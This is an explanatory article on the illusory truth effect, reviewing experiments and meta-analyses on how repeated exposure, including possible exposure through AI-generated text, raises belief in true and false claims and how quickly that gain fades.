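# How Repeated Exposure to AI-Generated Falsehoods Shifts Belief

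## What happens to belief when a claim is repeated?

People tend to rate a repeated claim as truer than a comparable new one, whether or not the claim is true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Researchers have studied it since the 1970s, and journalists began using it in the late 2010s to help explain fake news and political slogans. It is also relevant to generative AI, because chatbots, search summaries and automated accounts can show many people the same false claim many times at little cost. However, few experiments have used AI-generated text. Most of what psychologists know about the size of the effect comes from studies of trivia statements and, less often, news headlines.

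### The first experiment and the design that followed

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) reported the first experiment in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. They gave college students sixty plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and asked them how certain they were that each was true or false. Few students would have known the answers. One false statement, for example, named the capybara as the largest marsupial. The students rated a second list of sixty two weeks later and a third two weeks after that. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the other forty were new each time.

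On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the twenty repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7, while ratings of the unrepeated statements did not change. The rise appeared for both true and false statements, and the students had seen no arguments or evidence for any of them.

Most researchers since then have used a quicker design with two phases. In the exposure phase, people read or hear a set of statements. In the test phase, they judge the truth of a longer list. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) report in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* that about half of this list usually comes from the exposure phase and half is new. The effect is the difference between the average ratings of the repeated and new statements.

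Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026), in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media*, ran a typical repetition experiment with 165 people online. Participants first rated how interesting they found 52 German statements. After a five-minute filler task with coloured circles and geometric shapes, they saw 80 statements one at a time as Instagram-style posts, 40 repeated and 40 new, and pressed a key to judge each one true or false. The statements included "A beaver can fell more than 200 trees in a year" (true) and "Women get hiccups more often than men" (false). The researchers used two sets of 40 statements and varied which set each participant saw repeated, because otherwise the repeated statements might have been more plausible to begin with.

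The odds that a participant answered "true" were 6.94 times as high for repeated statements as for new ones, which is an unusually strong effect. The researchers had picked statements so hard to judge that their actual truth had no detectable influence on the answers, which probably made repetition more influential.

### Incidental exposure

Participants in this research usually meet a claim while doing something other than judging its truth, such as rating how interesting it is. This is called incidental exposure. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) sorted experiments by what people did in the exposure phase. People performed an unrelated task in 213 of the results, just read or listened in 73, and judged truth from the start in only 78.

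Someone scrolling a feed is in much the same position as a participant in a repetition experiment. Each claim is on screen for a few seconds while the reader wonders whether the post is funny or worth opening. A person who skims an AI summary above the search results is usually looking for one fact and sees several others. If one of those other claims turns up again the following week, that second encounter corresponds to the test phase.

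Laboratory studies are an imperfect analogy for posts and AI summaries. Laboratory statements usually appear without a source, whereas a post has an author and a summary carries a company's name. The person reading the summary also asked the question, and may care whether the answer is right. That could matter a good deal, because people who judge a claim's truth when they first see it show a much smaller effect of repetition later.

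### From ratings to an effect size

Researchers turn such ratings into a single number by subtracting the average rating of new statements from that of repeated ones. In an invented example, forty people rate statements in a test phase from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"). One of them, Maria, rates four repeated statements 4, 5, 3 and 4, and four new ones 4, 3, 4 and 3. Her averages are 4.0 and 3.5, so her gain from repetition is half a point. Some of the others gain less, and a few rate the repeated statements lower than the new ones. Across all forty people, repeated statements average 3.9 and new ones 3.6, an average gain of 0.3 points.

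A gain of 0.3 on a six-point scale is hard to compare with a gain on a seven-point scale or a 100-point slider. Researchers therefore divide the gain by the spread of the ratings (the standard deviation, which measures how far people typically lie from the average). If the spread here is 0.8, the result is

d = (3.9 − 3.6) / 0.8 = 0.375.

Small samples overstate this ratio slightly, so the last step is to multiply it by a correction factor, J = 1 − 3 / (4(n − 1) − 1), where n is the number of people. For forty people J is 0.98, which gives

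g = 0.98 × 0.375 = 0.37.

This is the effect size (g): the difference between two average ratings, divided by the spread of the ratings and corrected for small samples.

The example's g of 0.37 equals the average that Ye and colleagues found for the whole field. A person would gain 0.3 points by rating twelve of forty repeated statements one step higher and leaving the other twenty-eight unchanged. If people's averages follow a bell curve, a typical average for repeated claims would be higher than about 64% of the averages for new ones. Both averages in the example are near the middle of the scale, where people are mostly guessing, and repetition has shifted their guesses toward "true" without turning disbelief into conviction.

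g depends as much on the spread as on the gain. The same 0.3-point gain would give a g of about 0.25 if the spread were 1.2, and about 0.6 if it were 0.5. This is a problem when researchers pool old studies, because many of the papers never reported the spread.

When people can answer only "true" or "false", researchers often measure the effect of repetition with an odds ratio, which is the odds of answering "true" for repeated claims divided by the odds for new ones. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (Lesche and Stump, 2026) describes a collection of raw answers from dozens of experiments, and the running analysis on the TED website gives a ratio of 1.79. So if people call new claims true half the time, they call repeated ones true about 64% of the time. In the experiments with rating scales, the average rating rises from about 50 for new claims to about 58 for repeated ones,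 on a scale of 0 to 100.

### The average across 182 studies

Ye and colleagues pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated an effect of g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The uncorrected average was 0.57, according to the *Supplementary Information* (2026) to their paper.

Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none. Researchers usually check for it with a funnel plot, which charts each study's effect size from left to right and its precision from bottom to top. Without bias, the large, precise studies cluster at the top and the small ones scatter evenly to both sides below, forming an upside-down funnel. The plot that Ye and colleagues drew is lopsided, with many small studies showing large, statistically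 significant effects on the right and few small studies with null or negative results to balance them. Ye and colleagues also cite a count by Henderson and colleagues in which 96% of studies reported a significant effect, a higher share than unbiased sampling would normally produce.

Their correction, which has the unlovely name PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error), fits a line through all the results:

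effect = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error)².

The standard error measures a study's imprecision, so b₀ is the expected effect in a perfectly precise study and serves as the corrected average. The first draft of the paper did not include this correction. According to the published *Peer Review File*, a statistical reviewer asked for it and warned that the uncorrected figures were probably inflated. The correction lowered the estimate by about a third.

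The estimate of 0.37 is less exact than its confidence interval suggests, for two reasons. First, PEESE becomes unreliable when studies differ a lot from one another, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, and these studies do. Second, some of the data needed for the calculation were missing. The spread was missing for 136 of the 366 effect sizes, and the correlation between people's ratings of repeated and new statements was missing for 282. Ye and colleagues filled the gaps with typical values from other studies. Henderson and colleagues had met the same gaps a few years earlier and abandoned their own plan for a meta-analysis because they thought it would rest on overly strong assumptions. Ye and colleagues have a fair answer to that concern, because the estimate only moved between 0.35 and 0.44 when they filled the gaps with the most extreme values on record.

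The effect of repetition on belief varies widely across studies and people. Ye and colleagues estimate that real differences among studies account for 55% of the variation in results, differences among results within the same study for another 30%, and chance for the rest. Taken at face value, their variance figures imply that a new result could fall anywhere from about −0.5 to about 1.25. Part of that range comes from experiments that marked claims as false during the exposure phase, where repetition can even lower belief. The features that Ye and colleagues coded, such as the exposure task and the type of item, explain about 37% of the differences between studies. In the TED data, the typical gain from repetition is 0.08 on a rating scale of 0 to 1, but the gain varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.10. If those gains follow a bell curve, roughly a fifth of people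 show no gain or a negative one.

Repetition increases belief in true and false claims about equally. The average effect is 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but Ye and colleagues found no significant difference once they held the other features of the studies constant. They could have missed a modest difference, because more than half of the results come from mixed lists or do not say which statements were true. The effect was also about the same whether few or most of the statements on a list were true. Repetition alone therefore does little to change discernment, meaning how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. Whether it makes someone's beliefs more or less accurate depends on which claims are repeated.

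The earlier meta-analysis, *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), covered 51 studies and separated two ways of measuring the effect. One compares a person's ratings of the same claim at the first and second encounter, as Hasher and colleagues did. The other compares ratings of repeated and new claims in the test phase. Ye and colleagues used only the second comparison, which most recent studies use.

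| Analysis | Comparison | Corrected for publication bias? | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dechêne and colleagues | Same claim, first and second rating | No | 0.39 |
| Dechêne and colleagues | Repeated and new claims | No | 0.50 |
| Ye and colleagues | Repeated and new claims | No | 0.57 |
| Ye and colleagues | Repeated and new claims | Yes | 0.37 |
| TED (studies with open data only) | Repeated and new claims | No | 0.70 |

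The like-for-like comparison is the old 0.50 against the new 0.57, both uncorrected and both probably too high. The old 0.39 and the new 0.37 measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that nothing has changed in sixteen years. Dechêne and colleagues reported that their funnel plot looked symmetrical, but Henderson and colleagues point out that the plot was neither printed nor formally tested. Dechêne and colleagues also had to fill in the spread for 23 of their 51 studies.

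### Trivia, Western samples and one-off ratings

Of the 366 effect sizes, 309 come from plain declarative statements, which in this field are mostly trivia. Only 43 come from headlines, where the average gain is smaller, and 12 from opinions or marketing claims. Researchers generally choose trivia that participants are unlikely to know, which helps isolate the effect of repetition but leaves little room for prior knowledge to counteract it. The samples are also geographically narrow. Ye and colleagues counted 49 sources from Europe, 47 from North America, and one each from Asia and South America, and they leave open whether people outside Europe and North America would respond the same way.

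Their average also covers only a single earlier encounter, because they left out experiments in which people encountered a claim two or more times before the test, so it doesn't show the effect of a tenth repetition. Nearly all the results (361 of 366) come from people who judged a mix of repeated and new claims, and Lesche and Stump note that the effect appears reliably only with such a mix. A feed of only familiar claims might produce a smaller effect.

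It is unclear how well these ratings measure belief. In three quarters of the test phases in TED, people rated claims on the same day as the exposure phase, on average less than four minutes after it. They had no stake in the claims and may never have thought about them again. Ye and colleagues also excluded studies that asked about belief or agreement instead of truth. Some evidence suggests that the shift is not just careless answering, since it persists when researchers pay people for accurate answers, and repetition also makes people more confident in their judgments. Repeated exposure to false headlines can also raise people's stated intention to share them, although stating an intention in a survey is not the same as posting, buying or voting.

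## Why does repetition make a claim feel true?

Repeating a claim gives a person no new evidence for it, but belief in it still rises. Most psychologists think this happens because repetition increases processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in information. A newer explanation, the referential account, attributes the rise to the links that reading a claim creates in memory. The two explanations overlap and could both be partly right, but they lead to different predictions about someone who reads a "false" label, forgets it, and later sees the claim again.

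### The fluency account

Suppose someone reads that women get hiccups more often than men. The sentence leaves a trace in memory, so they read it faster the next time they see it. They notice that it feels easy to read but not why, and they take the ease as a sign that it is true.

Repetition makes a claim feel true because people don't notice that repetition is what made it easy to follow. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) argue that people are more sensitive to their feelings than to the source of those feelings. An argument can be easy to follow because it is coherent, which is a fair reason to believe it, or because the reader saw it yesterday, and both kinds of ease feel much the same. People also tend to underestimate how much repetition affects their own judgments (Mattavelli, Bianchi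 and Motterlini, 2025).

If repetition raises belief by making a claim easier to take in, other things that make it easier should also raise belief, and they do. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, review studies in which people gave higher truth ratings to statements in high-contrast colours or readable fonts, and to sayings that rhyme. Just thinking that a claim is familiar can have the same effect. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2010), in *Remembering Makes Evidence Compelling*, describe a 1979 study by Bacon in which people gave higher ratings to statements they thought were repeats, whether or not they were.

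Ozubko and Fugelsang's experiment suggests that recalling a claim can have a similar effect to encountering it again. They gave 257 people moderately plausible factual statements and asked them to judge related conclusions based on those facts. Some people had the facts in front of them, while others had read them once and had to recall them. Those who recalled the facts relied on them more heavily than those who could see them (d = 0.74), and about as heavily as people who had read them four times. However, the researchers had told everyone to use the facts, so the experiment measures reliance better than belief.

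If the fluency account is right, a label marking a claim as false gives no protection once the reader has forgotten it. Reading the labeled claim still makes it easier to process next time, and that ease can last longer than the memory of the label. The reader would then believe the claim more than if they had never seen it.

### Learning that ease means "false"

Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn from experience to associate ease of processing with truth, because claims that are easy to process usually turn out to be true. He tested this by teaching people the opposite. In an experiment that Vogel and colleagues describe, participants first learned that statements in high-contrast colours were false and statements in low-contrast colours were true. They then judged a mix of repeated and new statements, and rated the repeated ones as less likely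 to be true, even though their training had involved only colours.

The reversal has limits. Silva and colleagues repeated the training in 2016, but varied colour contrast and repetition together in the final test. Participants distrusted the high-contrast statements but still trusted the repeated ones. People can evidently tell the ease that comes from contrast apart from the ease that comes from repetition when both are present, and they do not easily stop trusting what they have heard before.

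Changing the question can have a similar effect without any training. In *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020) showed people twenty statements for 2.5 seconds each, then asked whether each of forty statements had been used as fake news on social media. In the larger of two such experiments, 152 participants said yes to 56% of the repeated statements and 41% of the new ones.

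In a third experiment, the researchers asked half of the 200 participants whether each statement was true and the other half whether it was false. Repetition raised the share of "yes, true" answers from 51% to 69% and lowered the share of "yes, false" answers from 48% to 40%. This rules out the possibility that people say yes more often to anything they recognise.

Corneille and colleagues conclude that people interpret the ease of processing a claim according to the setting, and that many people now associate familiar claims on social media with fake news. But the fake-news question is ambiguous. It asks whether a claim has circulated, and a familiar claim may well seem like one that has, so someone could answer yes without doubting the claim much.

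Even if people learn what ease of processing signals, a single label they have forgotten does little to reduce belief in the claim it accompanied. Readers who see many labels in one place, such as a particular app, might learn to distrust familiar claims there, but they would then doubt some true claims too. In the fake-news experiments, repetition had about the same effect on true and false statements, so distrusting familiar claims in general would not help readers tell true from false.

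### Is it only liking?

People also come to like things more when they see them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. A repeated claim might seem truer only because it has become more pleasant. The fake-news results count against this explanation, because people applied the unpleasant label "fake news" more often to repeated statements.

Vogel and colleagues compared judgments of truth and prettiness. People first read trivia such as "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag." They then saw reworded versions ("Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys") mixed with new statements, each in high- or low-contrast colours. In the second of two experiments, 102 people rated either how true or how pretty each statement was on a six-point scale. They learned which rating to give only after the statement had disappeared, so they had to pay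 attention to both its content and its appearance.

| Rating | New content | Repeated content | Low contrast | High contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 3.79 | 4.61 | 4.08 | 4.32 |
| Prettiness | 3.38 | 3.54 | 2.82 | 4.10 |

Repeating the content raised truth ratings by 0.82 points and prettiness ratings by only 0.16, while contrast raised prettiness more than truth. The gain in perceived truth is therefore mostly separate from visual appeal. The experiment is less informative about whether people come to like the idea behind a repeated claim, since a person can enjoy an idea without caring how the sentence looks. Liking may still play some part. In the third experiment by Corneille and colleagues, repetition moved "true" answers by 18 percentage points and "false" answers by only 8, as expected if a pleasant feeling added a little to the effect on "true" answers.

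### The referential account

*A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect* (Unkelbach and Rom, 2017) proposed that people judge a claim by how well its parts fit together in memory. *The illusory certainty* (Stump, Voss and Rummel, 2024) gives the example of the claim that the California condor is the world's largest bird of prey. Most readers cannot check it, but they may know that condors are large and that California has large birds of prey, so the parts fit. If the claim names the California sparrowhawk instead, readers still know something about each part, but the parts don't fit.

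Reading a claim activates what a person already knows about its parts and links those ideas to one another. When the person sees the claim again, the ideas are already connected, and the person judges the claim to be true. In five experiments supporting this account, Unkelbach and Rom found that both the number of references in memory and their coherence affected judged truth. People also gave more credence to new statements that shared references with statements they had already read.

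One of their results is hard to explain by ease alone. After reading the false statement that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera, people responded faster to the true statement that *Falstaff* was his last, a sign that they processed it more easily, but they believed it less. According to Ye and colleagues, Udry and Barber conclude that repetition raises belief only if the meaning stays consistent. A statement does not raise belief in a later one that shares most of its words but connects them differently.

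Repetition can make a claim feel true even when the wording changes. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.63 when the second version kept only the gist and 0.36 when it was word for word. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 16 of the 366 results involved gist repetition. A false claim that a chatbot rewords for each user could still count as a repetition if the meaning stays the same.

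Vogel and colleagues dispute that the Verdi result refutes the fluency account. Response times include the time it takes to see a sentence as well as to understand it, so faster responses do not prove that understanding was easier. They also point out that ease of understanding depends on how well a claim fits what a person knows, which is close to what Unkelbach and Rom mean by coherent references. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the fluency account harder to test, because if "ease" includes fit with memory, the account makes nearly the same predictions as Unkelbach and Rom's.

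Experiments on implied claims give the referential account some further support. In *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, Mikell and Powell (2022) told participants they were taking a true/false quiz, so they had no reason to trust the false statements in it, such as "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986." Participants later gave somewhat lower ratings to true statements that the false ones contradicted, such as that the shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Familiarity should only raise ratings, so it cannot explain this drop.

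The effect was small in the first experiment (0.17 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.35) and clearer in the second (0.38, from 0.21 to 0.55). When the researchers told a separate group that the false statements were facts, the effect was 0.53. Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, also found that repeating statements makes other statements that follow from them seem truer.

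The referential account makes it more plausible that a label can still work after the reader has forgotten it. Ye and colleagues suggest that when people judge a claim as they first read it, they may store the links between its parts as either true or false. If a reader accepts a "false" label at that moment, the links might stay marked as false after the label is forgotten. If the reader ignores the label, or it appears only later, the links would probably be stored as true. This is a possible explanation that needs a direct test. The account also implies that a false claim can affect belief in related claims that nobody has labelled.

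### When is it reasonable to trust a familiar claim?

In everyday life, a claim usually feels familiar because somebody asserted it. Mikell and Powell point out that communication depends on most speakers trying to tell the truth, so having heard a claim before is normally some evidence for it. In the laboratory, a statement is repeated only because an experimenter put it on two lists, so Begg, Anas and Farinacci were right about that setting when they wrote in 1992 that there was "no logical reason for repetition to affect rated truth".

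The strength of that evidence depends on how often people meet true and false claims. Let *p* be the share of true claims among those a person has to judge, *a* the chance of having met a true claim before, and *b* the chance of having met a false one. Then

P(true, given that it is familiar) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

If half the claims are true, and a person has already seen 30% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, then a familiar claim has a 75% chance of being true. Familiarity is useful here because the person has seen a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones. It would be useful even to someone who knew nothing about the subject.

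If automated accounts spread false claims until the person has met 30% of those as well, a familiar claim is true only half the time, the same as any other claim. If the person has met 60% of the false claims, a familiar claim is true only a third of the time, and familiarity is a reason for doubt. The person's feeling of ease would be the same in all three cases. Unkelbach's participants learned to distrust ease only after training with clear answers, but people scrolling a feed rarely find out which claims were false.

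Repeated encounters with a claim also need to be somewhat independent of one another to add evidence. Ten people who each checked the claim provide more evidence than one, but ten posts copied from the same invented article provide no more than the article itself. A reader who judges a claim by how easy it is to process cannot tell these cases apart.

Nobody knows how large *a* and *b* are in practice. Corneille and colleagues cite Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), who found that among fact-checked stories on Twitter, false ones spread further and faster than true ones. But fact-checkers choose which stories to check, and most claims never reach them. Corneille and colleagues know of no data that show whether relying on ease makes people more or less accurate overall.

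### Remembering the claim but not its source

People can come to believe a source's claims even when they know it is unreliable. Begg, Anas and Farinacci gave an influential explanation. According to *fMRI Evidence for the Role of Recollection in Suppressing Misattribution Errors*, a later brain-imaging study, they presented people with obscure statements, identifying some as true and some as false and giving no information about the rest. They argued that people later judge the statements using two separate kinds of memory. Familiarity comes automatically, but recollecting where a statement came from, or that somebody called it false, takes deliberate effort and can fail while familiarity remains.

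In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl (2009) used a statistical model to separate how easily people process a claim from how they interpret that ease. They found that repetition increases ease automatically, but that people have some control over how they interpret it.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on remembering a label. In the Instagram-style experiment by Stump and colleagues, a typical participant called about 54% of new statements and 89% of repeated ones true. Imagine that every repeated statement had first appeared with a "false" label, that people who remember the label always answer "false", and that people who forget it answer as if it had never been there. If *r* is the share of labels people remember, they will call

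(1 − r) × 89%

of the repeated statements true. This equals the 54% for new statements when *r* is about 0.39. If people remember 60% of the labels, they believe the labelled statements less than new ones (36%). If they remember only 20%, they believe them more (71%). With the smaller average effect in the TED database, 64% against 50%, remembering 22% of the labels would be enough to break even.

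The label still helps, since the figure would be 89% without it instead of 71%. But people would have been better off never seeing the claim. The calculation assumes that memory for labels and familiarity are independent, and real experiments with labelled sources are more complicated.

### Thinking one knew it already, and feeling sure

People who forget where they encountered a claim sometimes attribute it to the wrong source. *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along?* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes four experiments by Speckmann and Unkelbach, each with about 190 people. Participants read 25 trivia statements, then saw those and 25 new ones and said which they had known before the study. They more often claimed to have known the repeated statements, including false ones such as "Golf was originally called mintonette." When the researchers asked where they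 had learned a fact, offering options such as a book, television or the internet, very few admitted that they had not known it after all.

This illusion of prior knowledge could make a label ineffective even when the label was clear at the time. A person who believes they learned something from a book has no reason to wonder whether it came from an unreliable account. People can also have this illusion about claims they disbelieve. In one of the four experiments, people were slightly more likely to say they had already known a false statement was false if the statement had been repeated.

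Repetition makes people more confident in their judgments of a claim, and this gain does not depend on whether the judgments are correct. *The illusory certainty*, by Stump and colleagues, calls this the illusory certainty effect and analyses 29,490 judgments by 247 people in three sets of data. Ten minutes after the exposure phase, participants were 0.62 to 0.75 points more confident about repeated statements than about new ones, on a six-point scale. In the Instagram-style experiment, the gain was 1.34 points.

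Repetition can move people's belief in a claim and their confidence in that judgment in different directions. After ten minutes, people in all three data sets were more confident in their judgments of repeated statements, even when they had judged them false. Stump and colleagues worry that repeating a correction could therefore make people who reject it surer of their rejection. Their results give only limited support for this, because the statements were trivia that nobody had strong views about, and a week later repetition no longer made people more confident in their "false" answers.

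## How much does belief move, and for how long?

The average effect of 0.37 describes people who encountered a claim once and then judged it, usually on the same day. A political slogan or a false claim about a medicine may reach the same person dozens of times over several months. To estimate the effect on that person, we also need to know how much each further repetition adds and how quickly the gain fades. Psychologists have measured both, mostly with trivia, and found that further repetitions add less and less and that most of the gain from a single exposure is gone within a month.

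### Each repetition adds less

*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) reports two experiments with true but little-known statements, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days". In the first, 51 people rated how interesting they found 50 statements, each shown one, three, five, seven or nine times in random order. In the second, 57 people aged 18 to 35 did the same with 32 statements shown up to 27 times, in a session lasting more than an hour. A week later, both groups rated the truth of old and new statements from 1 to 6.

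| Earlier exposures (n) | Average rating, first experiment (gain) | Average rating, second experiment (gain) | Gain from the formula 0.4 × ln(1 + n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.27 (0.51) | 4.26 (0.62) | 0.28 |
| 3 | 4.51 (0.75) | – | 0.55 |
| 5 | 4.49 (0.73) | – | 0.72 |
| 7 | 4.49 (0.73) | – | 0.83 |
| 9 | 4.69 (0.93) | 4.78 (1.14) | 0.92 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 (1.08) | 1.18 |
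| 27 | – | 4.87 (1.23) | 1.33 |

Hassan and Barber concluded that the gain follows a logarithmic curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. It can be written as

gain = b × ln(1 + n),

where n is the number of earlier exposures, ln is the natural logarithm, and b sets the size of the effect. The 1 makes the gain zero for a new claim. The best-fitting b is 0.42 for the averages in the first experiment and 0.40 for those in the second. With b at 0.4, one exposure adds 0.28 points, nine add 0.92 and 27 add 1.33. Every doubling of 1 + n adds the same 0.28, so the two exposures after the first add as much as the first did, and the next four add that much again.

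In both experiments, a logarithmic curve fit people's ratings better than a straight line did, but the ratings leveled off more sharply than the curve. In the second experiment, a single exposure added 0.62 points, half of what 27 exposures added. Ratings rose by only 0.09 between 9 and 27 exposures, compared with 0.41 under the logarithmic formula. Hassan and Barber found no statistically significant differences among 9, 18 and 27 exposures, but with only 57 people they could have missed a small one.

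If the first exposure accounts for this much of the effect, a false claim shifts more belief in total by reaching many people once than by reaching a few people often. By the second experiment's figures, showing a claim once to each of 27 people adds about 17 rating points in total, while showing it 27 times to one person adds 1.2. Cutting a person's exposures from 27 to 9 lowers their rating by 0.09 points, compared with 0.62 for cutting them from one to zero.

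### Repetition by text message

In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel (2022) tested repetition in ordinary life. They sent 435 Americans five text messages a day for 15 days, each with a trivia statement and a request to rate how interesting it was. On day 16, participants rated the truth of ten key statements they had received 0, 1, 3, 7 or 15 times, along with some new ones.

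Belief again rose along a logarithmic curve and was still rising at 15 texts. It rose equally for true and false statements, a comparison Hassan and Barber could not make because they used only true ones.

The size of the gain is slightly uncertain. Fazio and colleagues report that ratings rose by 0.251 points for each unit of the natural logarithm, which makes b 0.25 and the gain from 15 texts 0.70 points on a six-point scale. But they also say they coded each doubling of views as one step in their statistical model. If 0.251 is the gain per doubling, b is 0.36 and 15 texts add one point. The coding favours the second reading, which is also closer to the 0.4 from Hassan and Barber's data.

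Whether the texts arrived on consecutive days or several days apart made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence about spacing because the consecutive texts all came just before the test, so their recency may have offset any stronger memory left by spaced repetition.

By contrast, Arkes, Boehm and Xu (1991) found in an earlier six-session experiment that belief rose at the second session and then levelled off. Fazio and colleagues suggest that this happened because participants rated the truth of the statements at every session, which weakens the effect of repetition. Hassan and Barber offer the simpler explanation that later gains are so small that comparing one session with the next will seldom detect them.

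Neither the fluency account nor the referential account of why repetition works specifies how much each repetition should add, so neither predicts this flattening. Fazio and colleagues explored it by adapting MINERVA 2, a computer model of memory from 1984. For each encounter with a statement, the model stores a copy that keeps about 60% of the statement's features. The statement's familiarity then depends on how closely it resembles all the stored copies taken together.

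When every stored copy of a statement was equally good, each encounter added about as much familiarity as the last, and the simulated ratings did not match the real ones. The ratings matched when the researchers made the copies worse as a statement became more familiar, as would happen if people paid less attention to things they had already seen. Fazio and colleagues caution that other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

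### Most of the gain fades within a month

Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, followed the same people for a month. British adults first sorted 64 trivia statements into topics such as geography and sport. They then rated the truth of 16 of these statements and 16 new ones on a seven-point scale, and did the same after a day, a week and a month. No statement appeared in more than one test, so people had seen each sorted statement only once before rating it. The analysis covered 567 people, 507 of whom completed all four tests.

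| Time since exposure | Repeated statements | New statements | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

Across all four tests, repeated statements received an average rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. More than two-fifths of the gain from repetition disappeared in the first day and about four-fifths within a month. The remaining gain was still statistically significant, but it was equivalent to one person in seven raising a rating by one step.

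The share of people who rated repeated statements higher than new ones also fell, from 75% in the immediate test to 61% after a month. If repetition had no effect, that share would be near 50%. In an exploratory analysis, the effect of repetition was larger for older participants at first but smaller after a month. The estimated effect fell from 0.76 to 0.11 for a 50-year-old and from 0.59 to 0.18 for a 25-year-old.

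This pattern counts against the idea that the effect grows as people forget where they read a claim. If forgetting were the main cause, the gain should have increased over the month. But the test is limited because the statements came with no source or label to forget.

The gain after a week was 0.27 here and 0.51 to 0.62 after one exposure in Hassan and Barber's experiments, even though they used a shorter scale. The two teams used different statements and exposure tasks, and it is unclear which difference matters. Either way, b does not carry over from one setting to another.

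### Why pooled studies show no clear trend

In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.46 in studies that tested people immediately, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week, and 0.25 after more than a week. These averages fall with delay, but not steadily. When they held other features of the studies constant, the only significant difference was that the effect was smaller later the same day than within a week, which is the opposite of fading. Dechêne and colleagues had found no trend with delay either.

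Both results can be true because the meta-analyses compare different studies, which differ in much more than delay. The exposure task is a likely cause of the discrepancy. Repetition has much less effect when people judge a claim's truth the first time they encounter it, but Ye and colleagues note that this protection seems to wear off after about two days. It therefore shrinks the effect mainly in studies with short delays. Nadarevic and Erdfelder, for instance, found no effect after ten minutes and a clear one after a week. Henderson and colleagues suspect that people who have just rated a claim try to stay consistent with their first rating.

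This could hide real fading. As an invented example, suppose that the effect falls from 0.6 on the same day to 0.3 a week later among people who only read the claims, and that an early truth judgment cuts the same-day effect to 0.1 but doesn't change the one-week effect. If half of the same-day studies ask for an early judgment, their average effect is 0.35, so the apparent drop over the week is only 0.05 instead of 0.3.

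Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few studies of each kind to detect such combinations. Their estimate for delays of more than a week is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.44. The month-long experiment is better evidence about fading because it tested the same people in the same way each time, but it is a single study of British adults and neutral trivia.

### Headlines, posts and claims that are hard to judge

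The effect is often smaller outside trivia lists. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.17 for headlines (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.34) and 0.41 for standard statements (0.33 to 0.48). They suggest the difference arises because researchers who study headlines often don't choose ambiguous ones, and because the look of a social media post may make readers wary.

The Instagram-style experiment by Stump and colleagues seems to contradict the second reason, since repetition raised the odds of a "true" answer nearly sevenfold. The researchers randomly assigned 82 participants to see posts with like counts and 83 to see the same posts without them. Repetition had about the same effect in both groups. The number of likes had a small effect, mainly on new statements. A count of 20,000 or more raised the odds of a "true" answer by about a third compared with a count of 2,000 or less.

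The experiment differed from a real feed. Participants first read the claims as plain text and saw them as posts, without pictures, only in the test. Most importantly, the researchers deliberately chose statements that were hard to judge. According to their statistical model, participants relied on knowledge for fewer than 1% of answers, and on the ease that came from repetition for about 74% of answers to repeated statements.

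Repetition has large effects on statements that are hard to judge, partly because of arithmetic. Suppose repetition always multiplies the odds of a "true" answer by 1.79, the average in the TED database. A claim that half of people would believe when new then gains 14 percentage points, while one that only 5% would believe gains about 4. The same multiplier changes the percentage more when people are undecided. Using a simulation and an experiment, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) similarly concluded in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* that repetition raises belief in all statements, including the obviously true or false.

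Béna and colleagues found that repetition increased perceived truth about four times as much for trivia as for conspiracy theories, but their trivia were also more plausible. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, tested whether the difference in plausibility explains the gap. They paired each conspiracy theory with a false trivia statement that people found equally believable. For example, they paired the claim that vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices with the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone over land.

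Among 296 Americans, repetition raised the average rating of conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91 and that of trivia from 2.80 to 2.95, on a six-point scale. The difference between these increases was not significant in the main analysis, although a follow-up analysis of individual ratings found a small difference. The study was too small to determine whether a difference that size is real.

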